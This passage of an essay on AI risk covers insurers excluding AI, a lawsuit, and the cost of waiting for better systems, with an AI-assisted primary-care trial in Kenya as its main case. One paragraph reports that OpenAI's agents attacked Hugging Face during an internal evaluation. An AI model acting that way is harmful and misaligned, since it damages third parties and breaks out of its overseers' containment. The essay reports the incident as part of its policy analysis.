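Insurers can act sooner than lawmakers, and they care about how widely an AI error can be repeated, which the cost rule leaves out. In *AI's fatal flaw that can destroy lives, businesses and insurance firms* (Wood, 2026), Eric Lowenstein, who runs an Australian agency that insures healthcare providers, points out that a human makes an error once, whereas an AI system could repeat it "across thousands of patients, often invisibly for months".

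Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 patients, each of whom has a 1% chance of suffering an error in a given year. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect between about 80 and 120 in most years and set its prices accordingly. If instead there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects every patient, the insurer will see no errors in most years and 10,000 in a year when the fault occurs. The average is 100 errors a year in both cases, but in the second case the insurer might not survive the bad year.

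Some insurers have therefore begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Two months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims linked to AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. A hospital with such a policy would have to pay for the model's errors itself, which gives it a strong reason to review more of the model's work or stop using the model.

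An insurer may add an exclusion only because it can't estimate the risk, so an exclusion doesn't mean that a system is dangerous. Lowenstein thinks the first question for a client is whether it knows which AI systems it uses, where it uses them, and what data they can see. He finds that most organisations can't fully answer. He also thinks safe AI depends far more on people and training than on technology, which fits the results of the Oxford trial.

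Lawsuits can make companies pay for harm they cause to third parties. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If courts accept such arguments, developers will have to count other people's losses when deciding how much to spend on containment.

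The case also covers conduct that conditions on use would miss, because OpenAI was running the agents in an internal evaluation and had not sold them to anyone for a high-risk purpose. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and can't fully compensate for damage that exceeds the company's assets. It could also discourage careful testing if developers fear that a record of failed tests will be used to prove they foresaw the problem. Courts could avoid this by treating a failure to test as at least as serious as a record of failed tests.

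### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a more reliable system has a downside whenever the current one would do better than what people have now. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same streets, so more people would have been hurt if regulators had required perfection.

Clinics in Kenya are a harder case. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to ask, provide much of Kenya's primary care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model that checked their notes during the consultation and flagged possible mistakes. The trial covered 9,691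 patients at 16 clinics.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the model prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The trial therefore didn't show that the model helped patients, though it probably didn't make treatment failures much more common either. But the officers who used it wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

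The model cost about four cents per patient. If it really prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs $8, not counting installation and staff training. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. At these prices, even a small benefit to patients would justify using the model, unless it sometimes does serious harm.

The trial is much less informative about serious harm. Independent reviewers found no serious event caused by the model among the 4,693 patients in the AI group's main analysis. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 1,600. The researchers estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

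Here the model was checking people, so its advice could help only if they acted on it. Experts examined 1,000 cases where the model had raised its most serious kind of alert. They rated its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions on whether to follow it were unjustified. The benefit might therefore have been larger if the officers had followed more of the good advice while still rejecting the bad.

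AI isn't always better than the human alternative. In the Oxford trial, people without a chatbot did at least as well as those with one, so waiting to deploy those models for that use would have done no harm. The alternative also varies by place, so a tool that adds nothing for a patient who can see a specialist tomorrow may be valuable to one who can't see a doctor at all.

The prospect of a better model next year is also a weak reason to wait. Suppose today's tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients and causes one, and next year's will prevent five and cause none. A network of clinics with 100,000 patients a year would have 400 more failures if it waited for the better tool than if it used today's and then switched. Waiting makes more sense if the harm could be catastrophic, if the network couldn't easily go back, or if nobody has measured whether the tool helps.

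In the last case, waiting helps only if someone takes the measurement in the meantime. Microsoft plans to do so for MAI-DxO with Beth Israel Deaconess, though EconoTimes reports that it has not given a start date. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. If the patients' treatment follows the physicians' judgment, the hospital can find out how often the system is wrong before anyone relies on it. The study will also test whether the system can get the facts it needs from people who are ill and don't know which of their symptoms matter.
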